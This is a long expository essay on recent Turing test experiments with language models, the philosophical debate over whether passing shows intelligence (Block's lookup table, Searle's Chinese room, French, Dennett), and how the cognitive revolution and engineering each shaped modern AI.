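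They had predicted that the machine would fail, because models see much less Finnish than English in training and the Finnish that people speak and text differs a good deal from the formal written language. But of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, which is about what guessing would produce.

This is weaker evidence than the San Diego results, because with 33 clear verdicts the judges' true accuracy could be anything from about a third to about two thirds. It does show that a model can write a usable persona when asked. Jones and Bergen's basic prompt told GPT-4.5 to start playing straight away, so it had no chance to write one first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra planning step rather than the newer model.

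### More time, or more questions

Sceptics often expect machines to fail in longer conversations, and Jones and Bergen's data provide some support for this. Among people from Prolific, Llama's win rate was 65% in games of up to five minutes and 56% in games of fifteen, while ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Both drops are in the expected direction, though each could be chance. In the shorter games, interrogators who talked for longer were also more accurate against Llama, but in the 15-minute games the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

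Temtsin and colleagues likewise found that the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right, but nearly everyone was right about the machine, so little can be learned about it from this result. Zhang and colleagues, who used conversations of up to eight exchanges, did find that interrogators improved with more exchanges when questioning the Llama model without safeguards.

A game's length in minutes is also a poor measure of how hard the test is. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but each participant was judge and witness at once, and a typical judge asked only five questions. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games left room for about eleven questions to each witness. None of these experiments shows what would happen after a hundred questions.

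### What judges know and what they look for

Judges do much worse when they can't ask questions. In the main conversation task, Zhang and colleagues had people read finished transcripts and label each speaker as human or machine. Readers correctly identified humans 66% of the time but machines only 47% of the time, even though several of the machines were weak by current standards. In conversations between two machines, readers labelled the chatbot Blenderbot human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they did the people in all-human conversations. Headlines about AI "passing as human" often rely on tests like this, in which judges can't ask questions.

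The evidence is mixed on whether knowledge of AI helps people tell machines from humans, but expertise may help even if ordinary familiarity does not. Jones and Bergen found that neither people's self-reported knowledge of language models nor how often they used chatbots predicted their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts to read transcripts. The experts identified machine responses more often than other readers did, but were no better at recognising humans.

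Shared background may matter too. The San Diego undergraduates did better than the Prolific group with every kind of question but one, and Jones and Bergen suspect it helped that they could ask a supposed fellow student about campus slang and lunch spots. Segersven and Henttonen cite a 2025 test among rock climbers in which a language model used climbers' slang fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

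Judges can also be confidently wrong about what machines cannot do. In the Finnish test, 16 participants treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 of their verdicts. Only 2 of those verdicts were right and 15 were wrong, because the machine usually wrote more colloquially than the human. In older experiments where people imitated members of another social group, a witness's language had been the best clue to an impostor, but judges who relied on language in the Finnish test did worse than chance. Those who asked about memories and tastes did a little better than chance, and those who probed for known weaknesses of language models may have too.

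Machines' replies still differ from human ones in ways that people miss. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical program on labelled examples, and it identified machines from single sentences 67% of the time. Human readers identified them 47% of the time, even with whole transcripts. General-purpose chatbots also seem to miss these differences unless someone trains them to notice them. Agarwal (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* that seven chatbots acting as judges identified only three AI participants in 98 tests.

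A person's friends might be the most demanding judges of an imitation. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one of the researchers, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and an archive of about 434,000 messages from more than ten years of private conversations. In games of up to ten minutes, twenty of his friends had to decide which of two chat partners was him. They chose the system over another friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the man himself over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The imitation was harder than in a standard Turing test, but the judges were less suspicious because they did not know that a machine was taking part. Only six of the twenty suspected it when the researchers asked afterwards. Those who found messages suspicious mentioned repeated phrases, too many emojis, and a failure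 to push back when someone insulted him.

### The bet for 2029

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each staked $10,000, and the money will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and experience of the world, and that a machine could not get these from text. Kurzweil expected computing power and knowledge of the brain to advance fast enough for a machine to pass by 2029.

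Their rules are far stricter than those of any experiment described so far. Three judges each interview four candidates, one machine and three humans, for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. The machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans.

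With only three judges, luck would still play a part. Suppose a machine has a 30% chance of fooling each judge, and the judges decide independently. It would meet the first condition, fooling at least two judges, about 22% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³), although some of those wins would not count under the ranking rule. With a 50% chance of fooling each judge, it would meet the first condition half the time.

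The experiments of 2025 and 2026 make Kurzweil's side look much stronger than it did when Eugene Goostman was the best-known contender. They do not settle his bet with Kapor, because the longest conversations contained few questions and the interrogators were mostly students and paid volunteers. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest trying games of an hour or more, expert interrogators, and rewards for correct answers. Temtsin and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that they did "not dare to estimate" when a machine might have any chance of passing their version of the test, and recalled Turing's own estimate of "at least 100 years", which means 2052 at the earliest. The bet stays open until the end of 2029.

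## Does passing the test show that a machine is intelligent?

A machine that passes the Turing test has held its own in conversation. Concluding from this that it is intelligent takes two premises:

1. Interrogators cannot tell the machine from a human in open conversation.
2. Only something intelligent could manage that.

If both premises are true, the machine is intelligent. The San Diego experiments support the first premise for conversations of up to 15 minutes, though most interrogators made small talk, which is not the most probing kind of open conversation. Philosophers have argued mainly about the second. In the preprint of *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen cite a count of more than 800 claims and counter-arguments about whether a machine could pass and what passing would mean.

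Turing defended the second premise against Geoffrey Jefferson, the neurosurgeon who later joined him on the BBC. Jefferson had said in 1949 that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view means you can be sure a machine thinks only by being the machine, and that by the same reasoning nobody could be sure that other people think. To avoid endless argument, we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He also pointed out that examiners already play a version of the game when they ask follow-up questions in an oral examination to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". His dialogue about the summer's day and the winter's day was an example, and he doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep up answers like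 those.

### A table of every conversation

In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the computer scientist John McCarthy described a machine that could pass the test without thinking. It would look up each reply in a "dictionary" that held a response to everything anyone might type. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known version in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

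Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which the second speaker's lines are sensible. They might, for example, use the lines that Block's Aunt Bertha would type. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second line. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and types out the fourth line of one of them. It could go on like this for the whole hour without a slip, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of its replies, including any clever puns.

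He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant only because the grandmasters chose all the moves.

The obvious difficulty is the size of the table. Suppose the typists use 30 symbols and the conversation runs to 1,000 characters, less than a page. There are then 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, possible conversations. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store some 10¹³⁹⁷ conversations. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the table would still be too large without them. Block considers a rough estimate that counts only meaningful sentences. If there are 10¹⁵ of them and an hour's conversation contains 100, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

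In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated the longest test that a memorizing machine could pass. People speak about 200 words a minute, and he assumed that each word carries about 5 bits of information, so the number of possible conversations doubles about 17 times a second. He generously allowed the machine to store one bit in every Planck volume, a space far smaller than an atomic nucleus. The machine's size is still limited, because signals from its most distant parts must arrive before the test ends. These assumptions give a limit of about 27 seconds. A machine one mile in radius, storing a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, could pass a test of less than 6 seconds. Typing is slower than speech, but even at 40 words a minute, Shieber's formula gives a limit of just over two minutes.

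Copeland therefore answers that the table shows only that an unintelligent machine could pass in an imaginary world very unlike ours. This does not undermine the test, because a criterion has to work only in the actual world.

Block anticipated this reply. He was arguing against the view that intelligence simply is the capacity to give sensible answers. That view is a claim about what the word means, so even a counterexample that nobody could build refutes it. Block seems right about that view, and Copeland seems right about Turing's. The second premise needs to be true only of machines that people can make, so the table is not a counterexample to it.

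Some philosophers still think the size of the table is irrelevant. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin argues that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, it is an open question how large such a system must be. He adds that we now have an answer, because language models produce generally good output and are much smaller than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

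Block's more practical point is that the machine need not be perfect. People misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a machine that did only as well as they do might pass with a much smaller table and some tricks like ELIZA's. This does threaten the second premise in the actual world, at least for short tests. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced a third of its judges that it was human, but hardly anyone thinks it was intelligent.

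The giant table is also less obviously unintelligent than it seems. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, asks us to suppose that scientists have written a program that models a human mind. Another program could then compute all of the first program's replies in advance and store them, which is a standard way to make software faster. Since nobody has to think up the answers, the programmers' wit no longer explains them. McDermott concludes that anyone who would credit the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. One could answer that any thinking happened while the table was being filled, and that looking up a reply is no more thinking than playing a recording is singing. Still, he is right that the table is not simply a trick.

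Language models do not work like Block's machine, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes as retrieving its answers from an enormous memory instead of processing questions flexibly. Even the larger Llama model is far too small to hold a list of all possible conversations, unless they are very short. It may repeat some passages from its training, but it has to compute most of its replies. McDermott mentions a proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek that the test should also require a machine to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress what it knows about the world. Language models would probably meet this condition. Block also thinks that if a machine's makers equip it with general methods of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own rather than theirs.

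All this suggests weakening the second premise to say that something unintelligent would be unlikely to pass. The philosopher James Moor reads the test this way, as a way to gather evidence that later discoveries might overturn. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* objects that Turing was interested in the nature of intelligence as well as the evidence for it. But Moor's version is easier to defend as a guide to what we should believe about a particular machine, because a merely possible exception does not refute it.

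### The Chinese room

Searle's objection would apply even to a machine that computes every reply. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but when people outside pass in questions in Chinese, he uses the rulebook to choose which characters to pass back, based on their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers could come from a native speaker, yet he understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer following the same rules does only what he does, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

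Searle was attacking a position he called strong AI, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad sums up as three beliefs: the mind is a computer program, the brain is irrelevant, and the Turing test is decisive. Searle meant the Chinese room to refute the third belief by describing something that passes the test without understanding.

The best-known response is the systems reply. Its proponents concede that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but point out that he is only part of a system, as a nerve cell is only part of a brain. If anything understands Chinese, they argue, it is the whole system, which also includes the rulebook, the characters and his notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system but still not know what a single character meant.

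Defenders of the systems reply don't think this settles the matter, because something inside the man may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. If someone asked in Chinese for a favourite food, the memorised program might produce the name of a dish the man has never tasted, and he would not know that he had named it. Arguably, he would then contain a second mind, whose thoughts would be as inaccessible to him as the activity of his own nerve cells. Searle found this absurd, and neither side has described an observation that would settle the disagreement.

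The Chinese room argument is also persuasive partly because the room is small. A man who did Llama 3.1 405B's multiplications by hand, at one a second, would need nearly 13,000 years to produce a single word. Intuitions about a man shuffling cards may not be a good guide to a process on that scale, though this does not show that the system understands.

Searle granted from the start that the room answers perfectly well, so his argument doesn't limit what machines can do. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) adds that his complaint applies equally to the accuracy and hallucination scores that researchers now use to evaluate language models, since those too measure only output. Searle gives us a reason to doubt the argument's second premise if "intelligent" means having a mind, but not if it means being able to do what intelligent people do.

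### Gullible judges

The table and the room are both imagined to give answers as good as a person's. In an actual test, judges may mistake poor answers for good ones. People readily attribute understanding to a program that has none, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect. Block recalls that Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. Block thought it silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible its interrogators are.

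Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, two AI researchers, developed this complaint in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). They pointed out that the rules specify almost nothing about the interrogator, although the result depends heavily on how clever and well informed that person is. They also thought the test was a badly designed experiment, because it counts failing to find a difference as a success, and a careless experimenter can always fail to find one. Jones and Bergen partly addressed this problem by including ELIZA as a control, which interrogators usually identified as a machine. This shows that the interrogators could detect a crude program, but not how good a program has to be before they stop detecting it.

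The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already defended the test in *Can Machines Think?* (1985) as a quick probe, a short check that nothing could pass without also being able to do many other intelligent things. He compared it to a test that counts a city as great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular French dish for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a city that offers all of them will almost certainly have much else to offer. Similarly, a witness who can explain a joke, follow an argument and say what would happen if someone tried to carry soup in a sieve must know a lot about the world.

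Dennett knew that people could abuse such a probe. A dull town could hire an orchestra, borrow a Rembrandt and advertise itself as great. He believed this had happened with programs such as PARRY, whose judges did not ask the questions that would have exposed it. He defended only the unrestricted test, in which interrogators can ask anything and use that freedom well.

Dennett's answer to the gullibility objection seems sound in principle, but it applies to a test that hardly anyone has run, because few interrogators ask probing questions. Jones and Bergen do report evidence that their models did more than exploit people's credulity. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, they say that a machine might fail for a superficial reason, such as an odd choice of words, but could not succeed through superficial tricks alone. That may be too strong, given that ELIZA fooled some of the same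 people, though it never came close to matching the humans.

### Too human a test

Other critics think the test is too demanding or measures the wrong thing. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French imagined islanders who have never seen any flying animal except a seagull. They decide that something can fly if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Aeroplanes, bats and hummingbirds can all fly, but they fail this test. The islanders have a test for flying like a seagull, and French thought Turing's game was likewise a test for thinking like a human.

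French argued that interrogators could always catch a machine by asking questions that draw on unconscious associations. For example, they could ask the witnesses to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear or a glamorous film star. Nobody is taught the answers, but people who share a language and a culture tend to give similar ones. The interrogator would put the questions to a sample of people beforehand, then pick as the human the witness whose ratings were closer to theirs. French concluded that a machine could pass only if it had experienced the world as humans do, with a body like ours.

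Language models have weakened this conclusion. They have no such experience, but they train on the writing of millions of people who have had it, and a word's associations show in how people use it. French himself later suggested, in a 2012 *Science* article, that enormous records of human life might let a machine answer such questions. His earlier survey, *The Turing Test* (2000), predicted that the test would remain relevant to later generations. None of the three-party experiments gave interrogators human ratings to compare with the witnesses' answers, so nobody knows how well the machines that passed would do against his method.

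A machine may also fail because it knows too much. At the first Loebner contest, in 1991, three judges mistook a human Shakespeare expert for a computer, and at least one of them thought that no human could know so much about the subject. Ten years earlier, Block had warned that judges might reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish" style of thought.

These objections show that an intelligent machine could fail the test, which Turing had accepted. They do not challenge the second premise, that an unintelligent machine could not pass. If French is right about how hard the test is when interrogators use his questions, passing that version would be more impressive. The objections also show that passing depends partly on things that have little to do with intelligence, such as knowing what people find silly and when to play dumb.

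Jones and Bergen draw a similar conclusion from their own experiments. They regard the test as a measure of humanlikeness and only indirectly of intelligence. In 1950 a lack of intelligence may have seemed the main thing that would give a machine away, so a test of humanlikeness would also have tested intelligence. As machines catch up intellectually, other differences decide more of the games, and the score becomes a weaker measure of intelligence than it once would have been.

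### Judging machines as we judge people

In February 2026 *Nature* published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?", a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who answered yes. (Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who worked with Jones.) They revived Turing's argument from the polite convention. As Daily Nous quotes them, when we assess other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads"; we infer their intelligence from how they talk, behave and solve problems. They think we should judge machines the same way.

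They based their case on more than the imitation game. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes their three tiers of evidence. The first, which they call Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires expert performance, including gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and argued that this was more than we ask of people before calling them intelligent.

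Maudlin objected that we do not judge people by behaviour alone. We also know that they are people, with brains like ours, and this affects what we infer from their behaviour. He gave the example of a shopper who can recognise fruit at a glance, but who would need to look more closely after learning that a factory made convincing imitations and that some might be on the shelves. Similarly, knowing that engineers trained a machine on human conversation should make us more careful about judging it by its behaviour.

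This seems right, and it is a good reason to treat a machine's small talk as weaker evidence than a person's. But some behaviour might still be enough. The shopper can still cut the fruit open, plant the seeds or eat it. When a machine does well at tasks quite unlike those it trained on, imitation becomes a less plausible explanation. Maudlin goes further and holds that output alone could never settle the matter, because of the lookup table.

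Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, that only the human mind is a black box. Nobody fully understands how brains produce thought, so we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation for what people do. We know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. In his view, this explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence, so showing that a machine was intelligent would require behaviour that its known mechanism could not explain.

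It is hard to see how any machine could meet that condition, since every machine does what its mechanism makes it do, and humans presumably do too. If neuroscientists fully explained how the brain produces speech, few people would conclude that humans had never been intelligent. The phrase "predicting text" also describes the task a model is trained to do, but little of the calculations it has learned to use, which its developers only partly understand.

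Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus also replied in *Nature*, and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and his colleagues of confusing an ever better approximation of intelligence with the real thing. They cite Eugene Goostman as a case where superficial cues and inexpert judges were enough for a reported pass. They also argue that quite different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell whether photographs had people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody infers that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

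They also describe a comparison in which language models and humans rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. This illustrates why agreement on easy cases proves little. But the researchers found the difference by looking at what the models did in harder cases, so the result counts much more against relying on a narrow sample of behaviour than against relying on behaviour at all.

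Chen and his colleagues' account of general intelligence raises another difficulty. They began with the common definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Later, answering the objection that language models have no bodies, they argued that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it conversed with us by radio. In the discussion on Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that such an alien might well be intelligent but fail the definition, if controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks that humans do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the commentary, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and argues that the answer to the question in the commentary's title is yes in one sense and no in another.

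### Conversation, ability and mind

What a pass supports depends on which of these senses someone has in mind. It most directly supports a claim about conversation. If interrogators cannot pick out a machine after 15 minutes of chat, then it can chat with interrogators of that kind for 15 minutes much as a person does. This conclusion requires no philosophical premise.

Inferring general ability from a pass requires Dennett's assumption that nothing could pass without being able to do a great deal else. That assumption has already failed for short tests. GPT-5 did at least as well as the humans in the 15-minute games, yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave it zero for long-term memory storage, which a 15-minute conversation never requires. Copeland's reply to Block does not answer this case, because GPT-5, unlike Block's table, exists in the actual world. A test lasting weeks, with interrogators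 who referred back to earlier conversations, might well have exposed the gap.

The effect of the persona prompt is further evidence that the test is a poor measure of general ability. The prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model's parameters, so its general ability stayed the same. Passing is better evidence that a machine has certain minimum abilities. To keep up a varied conversation, it must have a good command of language and some knowledge of everyday life, and no machine had either in 1950.

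Whether passing the test is evidence of a mind depends on what one already believes about minds. Someone who thinks that understanding is the ability to use language as people do will count a long, searching conversation as very good evidence. If Searle is right, however, a program would give the same answers whether or not it understood anything. A pass would then be equally likely in both cases, so by Bayes' theorem it should not change anyone's opinion about whether the program understands.

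## What did the cognitive revolution give to artificial intelligence?

When Turing proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator judges a witness only by what it types, many American psychologists studied people in much the same way. These behaviourists explained what people and animals do by their circumstances and past rewards, and left out inner processes that nobody could observe. During the cognitive revolution, other researchers came to see the mind as an information processor, like a computer, so a theory of thinking could also serve as a design for a machine.

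### Inside the black box

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), the behaviourist B. F. Skinner tried to extend his approach to language. He wanted to predict what people say using concepts such as stimulus, reinforcement and deprivation, which had fairly clear meanings in animal experiments. A hungry rat that gets food for pressing a lever will press it more often, and a thirsty child who gets milk for saying "milk" should likewise say it more often.

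In a famous review of the book, *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) argued that these notions lose their clear meaning outside the laboratory. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would say that some property of the painting controlled the response. But the person might equally have said "It's hanging too low". We learn which property was the "stimulus" only after hearing the remark, so the theory can't predict what the person will say. At the end of the review, Chomsky asked what built-in structure an "information-processing (hypothesis-forming) system" would need to work out a grammar from the language it hears, which an engineer could also ask about a machine.

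Psychologists had already begun to measure how much information people can handle. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reported that most people can repeat back only about seven items they have just heard, but can remember more by grouping items into "chunks". The twelve binary digits 110010111001 are too many for most people, but someone who has learned to read them in threes, as 6, 2, 7 and 1, has only four things to remember. What a person can recall therefore depends on how they encode it, and a description of the stimulus alone leaves that out. Seven had turned up in several kinds of experiment, but Miller suspected that this was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

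### How the Logic Theorist found a proof

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon went further and wrote a theory of thinking as a program, the Logic Theorist. *Allen Newell*, a biographical memoir from National Academies Press, dates the idea for it to December 1955. They developed the program with the programmer J. C. Shaw to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. Their 1956 report, *The Logic Theory Machine*, describes the program's methods as similar to those seen in human problem-solving.

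The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. To prove "if *p* implies not-*p*, then not-*p*", it searched the axioms and the theorems it already had for one of similar shape, and found "if *A* or *A*, then *A*". Replacing *A* with not-*p* gives "if not-*p* or not-*p*, then not-*p*". *Principia* defines "*p* implies *q*" as "not-*p* or *q*", so the program could complete the proof by rewriting "not-*p* or not-*p*" as "*p* implies not-*p*".

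If nothing matched, the program replaced the problem with an easier one. To prove *B*, it might find a known result of the form "*A* implies *B*" and then try to prove *A*. These shortcuts are heuristics, methods that often work but aren't guaranteed to. Newell, Shaw and Simon contrasted them with generating every possible proof in turn, which they estimated would take thousands of years to reach one of the theorems.

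The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems, according to its makers' report, which the logician Hao Wang quotes in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). Most of the 14 failures happened because the program ran out of time or memory. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that for theorem 2.85 the program found a new proof that was better than its inventors expected.

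Wang was unimpressed. In the summer of 1958 he had written a program that was not designed to imitate human thinking. It removed a formula's logical connectives one at a time until only letters remained, then checked whether the same letter appeared on both sides. It proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, most of it spent reading the input and printing the results. One proof that had taken the Logic Theorist 12 minutes took Wang's program about 3 seconds. He used a different computer, which may explain some of the gap, but hardly a factor of 240. He complained that Newell, Shaw and Simon had made heuristics look good by comparing them with a particularly inefficient alternative.

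This criticism works against a method for building capable machines, since Wang's less humanlike program won easily, at least in a branch of logic where an efficient complete procedure exists. It does not undermine a theory of human thought, because people do not prove theorems the way Wang's program did.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Twenty years later, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) stated the general principle they thought such programs supported: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." A physical symbol system is a machine that stores expressions made of symbols and can create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. Its symbols can stand for things. In a travel-booking program, for instance, "LHR" stands for Heathrow because what the program does with it depends on facts about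 Heathrow. Some expressions stand for processes, which the system can carry out.

"Sufficient" means that any such system, if large enough, could be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be such a system. Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean the same scope of intelligence we see in people, which is close to strong AI. They presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim, like the germ theory of disease, that could be false. Some philosophers, including Hubert Dreyfus, thought it was false.

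Newell and Simon looked to AI for evidence that symbols are sufficient for intelligence and to psychology for evidence that they are necessary. Psychologists recorded people thinking aloud while solving problems, worked out the steps they took, and wrote programs that took the same steps. Newell and Simon derived many of the basic ideas for the General Problem Solver, a successor to the Logic Theorist, from such recordings.

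If the mind is a symbol system, a sufficiently exact account of how people solve a kind of problem is already a program that a computer can run. Progress in psychology therefore looked like progress towards strong AI. The distance to strong AI would then be roughly the number of human abilities that nobody had yet written down in this form. Newell and Simon were confident enough in the approach to make forecasts with deadlines in the 1950s.

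But the hypothesis alone does not support the inference. Even if every intelligent system manipulates symbols, it need not use the same programs as a person, and Wang had shown that a different program could do much better. The hypothesis does not imply that psychologists can discover the human programs in a reasonable time either. Newell and Simon also counted the lack of any equally specific rival theory in their favour, but a rival appeared in the 1980s.

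### Three levels, and the quarrel over networks

In *Vision*, published in 1982 after his death, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system works out and why, the algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and what steps it takes, and the implementation level covers what physical parts carry out those steps. Two devices might both add numbers, one in decimal and the other in binary, and either might be made of gears or transistors. The Logic Theorist and Wang's program shared a task at the computational level but differed at the algorithmic level.

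In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their collaborators published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which revived connectionism. They proposed that thought comes from many simple units working at once rather than from a sequence of operations on symbols. One of their networks learned to turn English verbs into the past tense. It had no explicit rule for adding "-ed", yet at one stage of training it made errors like children's "goed". Critics replied that the timing of these errors depended heavily on how the researchers had arranged the training verbs.

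Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a deeper objection in 1988. They argued that human thought is systematic: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if the mind is a symbol system, because such a system builds both thoughts from the same parts. A network might learn one and not the other, so connectionists could not explain why people never seem to do so. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected that any network designed to guarantee systematic thought would be a symbol system built out of units. In Marr's terms, connectionism would then describe only the implementation of the mind.

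Language models have made part of this objection look weaker. They can handle a sentence about John and Mary and have little trouble when the names are swapped, although nobody programmed them with rules for combining symbols. They are less systematic about what they learn in training. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could often name a celebrity's parent but was much worse at naming the celebrity when given the parent. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can also say that a trained network handles sentences well because it has learned something like symbols. That may be true, but a theory defended this way loses its practical point, since the engineers did not need to know what the symbols were to build the network.

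### What engineers borrowed

The artificial neuron is older than the cognitive revolution. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described nerve cells as simple switches that turn on when enough of their inputs are on. Units in modern networks still add up weighted inputs and pass the total through a simple function. But real nerve cells send pulses whose timing can matter, and their branches also do some processing. The usual method of training networks, backpropagation, adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. Nobody has shown that the brain does this. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) stresses that artificial and biological networks resemble each other too slightly to support claims that a model thinks as humans do.

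Convolution owes more to research on the brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at a particular angle in one small part of the visual field. Other cells respond to such an edge anywhere in a slightly larger area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a layered network in 1980, and by 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a similar network to read handwritten digits by backpropagation. Their network applied the same small pattern detector at every position in the image. This was an engineering shortcut, since the brain has no known way to copy connection strengths from one place to another. Convolutional networks led the advance in image recognition after 2012, though the main language models don't use them.

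Reward-prediction learning is probably the most exact of these loans. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from the difference between the reward they get and the reward they expected. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give the rule in its usual form:

δ = r − V, and then V ← V + αδ

Here V is the expected reward, r is the actual reward, δ is the surprise and α is the learning rate. If the learning rate is 0.5 and an animal expecting a reward of 0.5 receives 1, the surprise is 0.5 and the expectation rises to 0.75. A second reward of 1 raises it to 0.875, and if no reward follows, it drops to about 0.44.

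In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended Rescorla and Wagner's idea so that a program could learn from changes in its own predictions before any reward arrived. A chess player does the same when she realises that her last move has lost the game and lowers her opinion of it before checkmate. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that some dopamine cells in monkeys fire much as this theory predicts, so the extended idea in turn helped brain science. Developers now also use rewards to train language models, and many of their methods compare the reward for an answer with the expected reward. Rescorla and Wagner's evidence came from conditioning experiments, which were central to behaviourism, so AI took one of its most useful psychological ideas largely from the tradition that the cognitive revolution had displaced.

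### What came from engineering

Google researchers working on machine translation introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. For each word, a transformer calculates how relevant the other available words are and blends in information from them in proportion. The researchers called this "attention", but they borrowed little more than the word from psychology. Human attention picks out a few things and neglects the rest, whereas a transformer can weigh every word in a long document and has nothing much like Miller's limit of seven. The researchers favoured the design partly because chips can process all the words of a training text at once, which made training much faster.

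Engineers also supplied the scale. Meta trained the larger Llama 3.1 model on more than 15 trillion words and pieces of words, using thousands of chips of a type first developed for video games. No theory of the mind required that much text, and according to theories of how children learn language, far less should be enough.

Next-word prediction has roots in both information theory and cognitive science. Around 1950 Claude Shannon estimated how much information English carries by having people guess the next letter of a text. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in simple sentences, and it learned to represent nouns and verbs differently even though neither category was labelled in its training data. His network was a forerunner of language models, though its design was quite different and its vocabulary was only a few dozen words.

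*Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) concludes that language technology and the science of language have steadily grown apart, and that language models "bear only a distant relationship to cognitive models of human language". That seems right about the theories, but it may understate what cognitive scientists contributed to AI. Psychologists such as Rumelhart did much to revive neural networks when most AI researchers were working with symbols.

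### Did cognitive science become one science?

The founders of cognitive science hoped that its disciplines would grow into a single science with integrated theories. In *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) examined whether this had happened, using two indicators based on publications and two based on institutions. They found that psychology had largely absorbed the field and that universities showed a "striking lack of curricular consensus". They concluded that a coherent interdisciplinary field had never formed.

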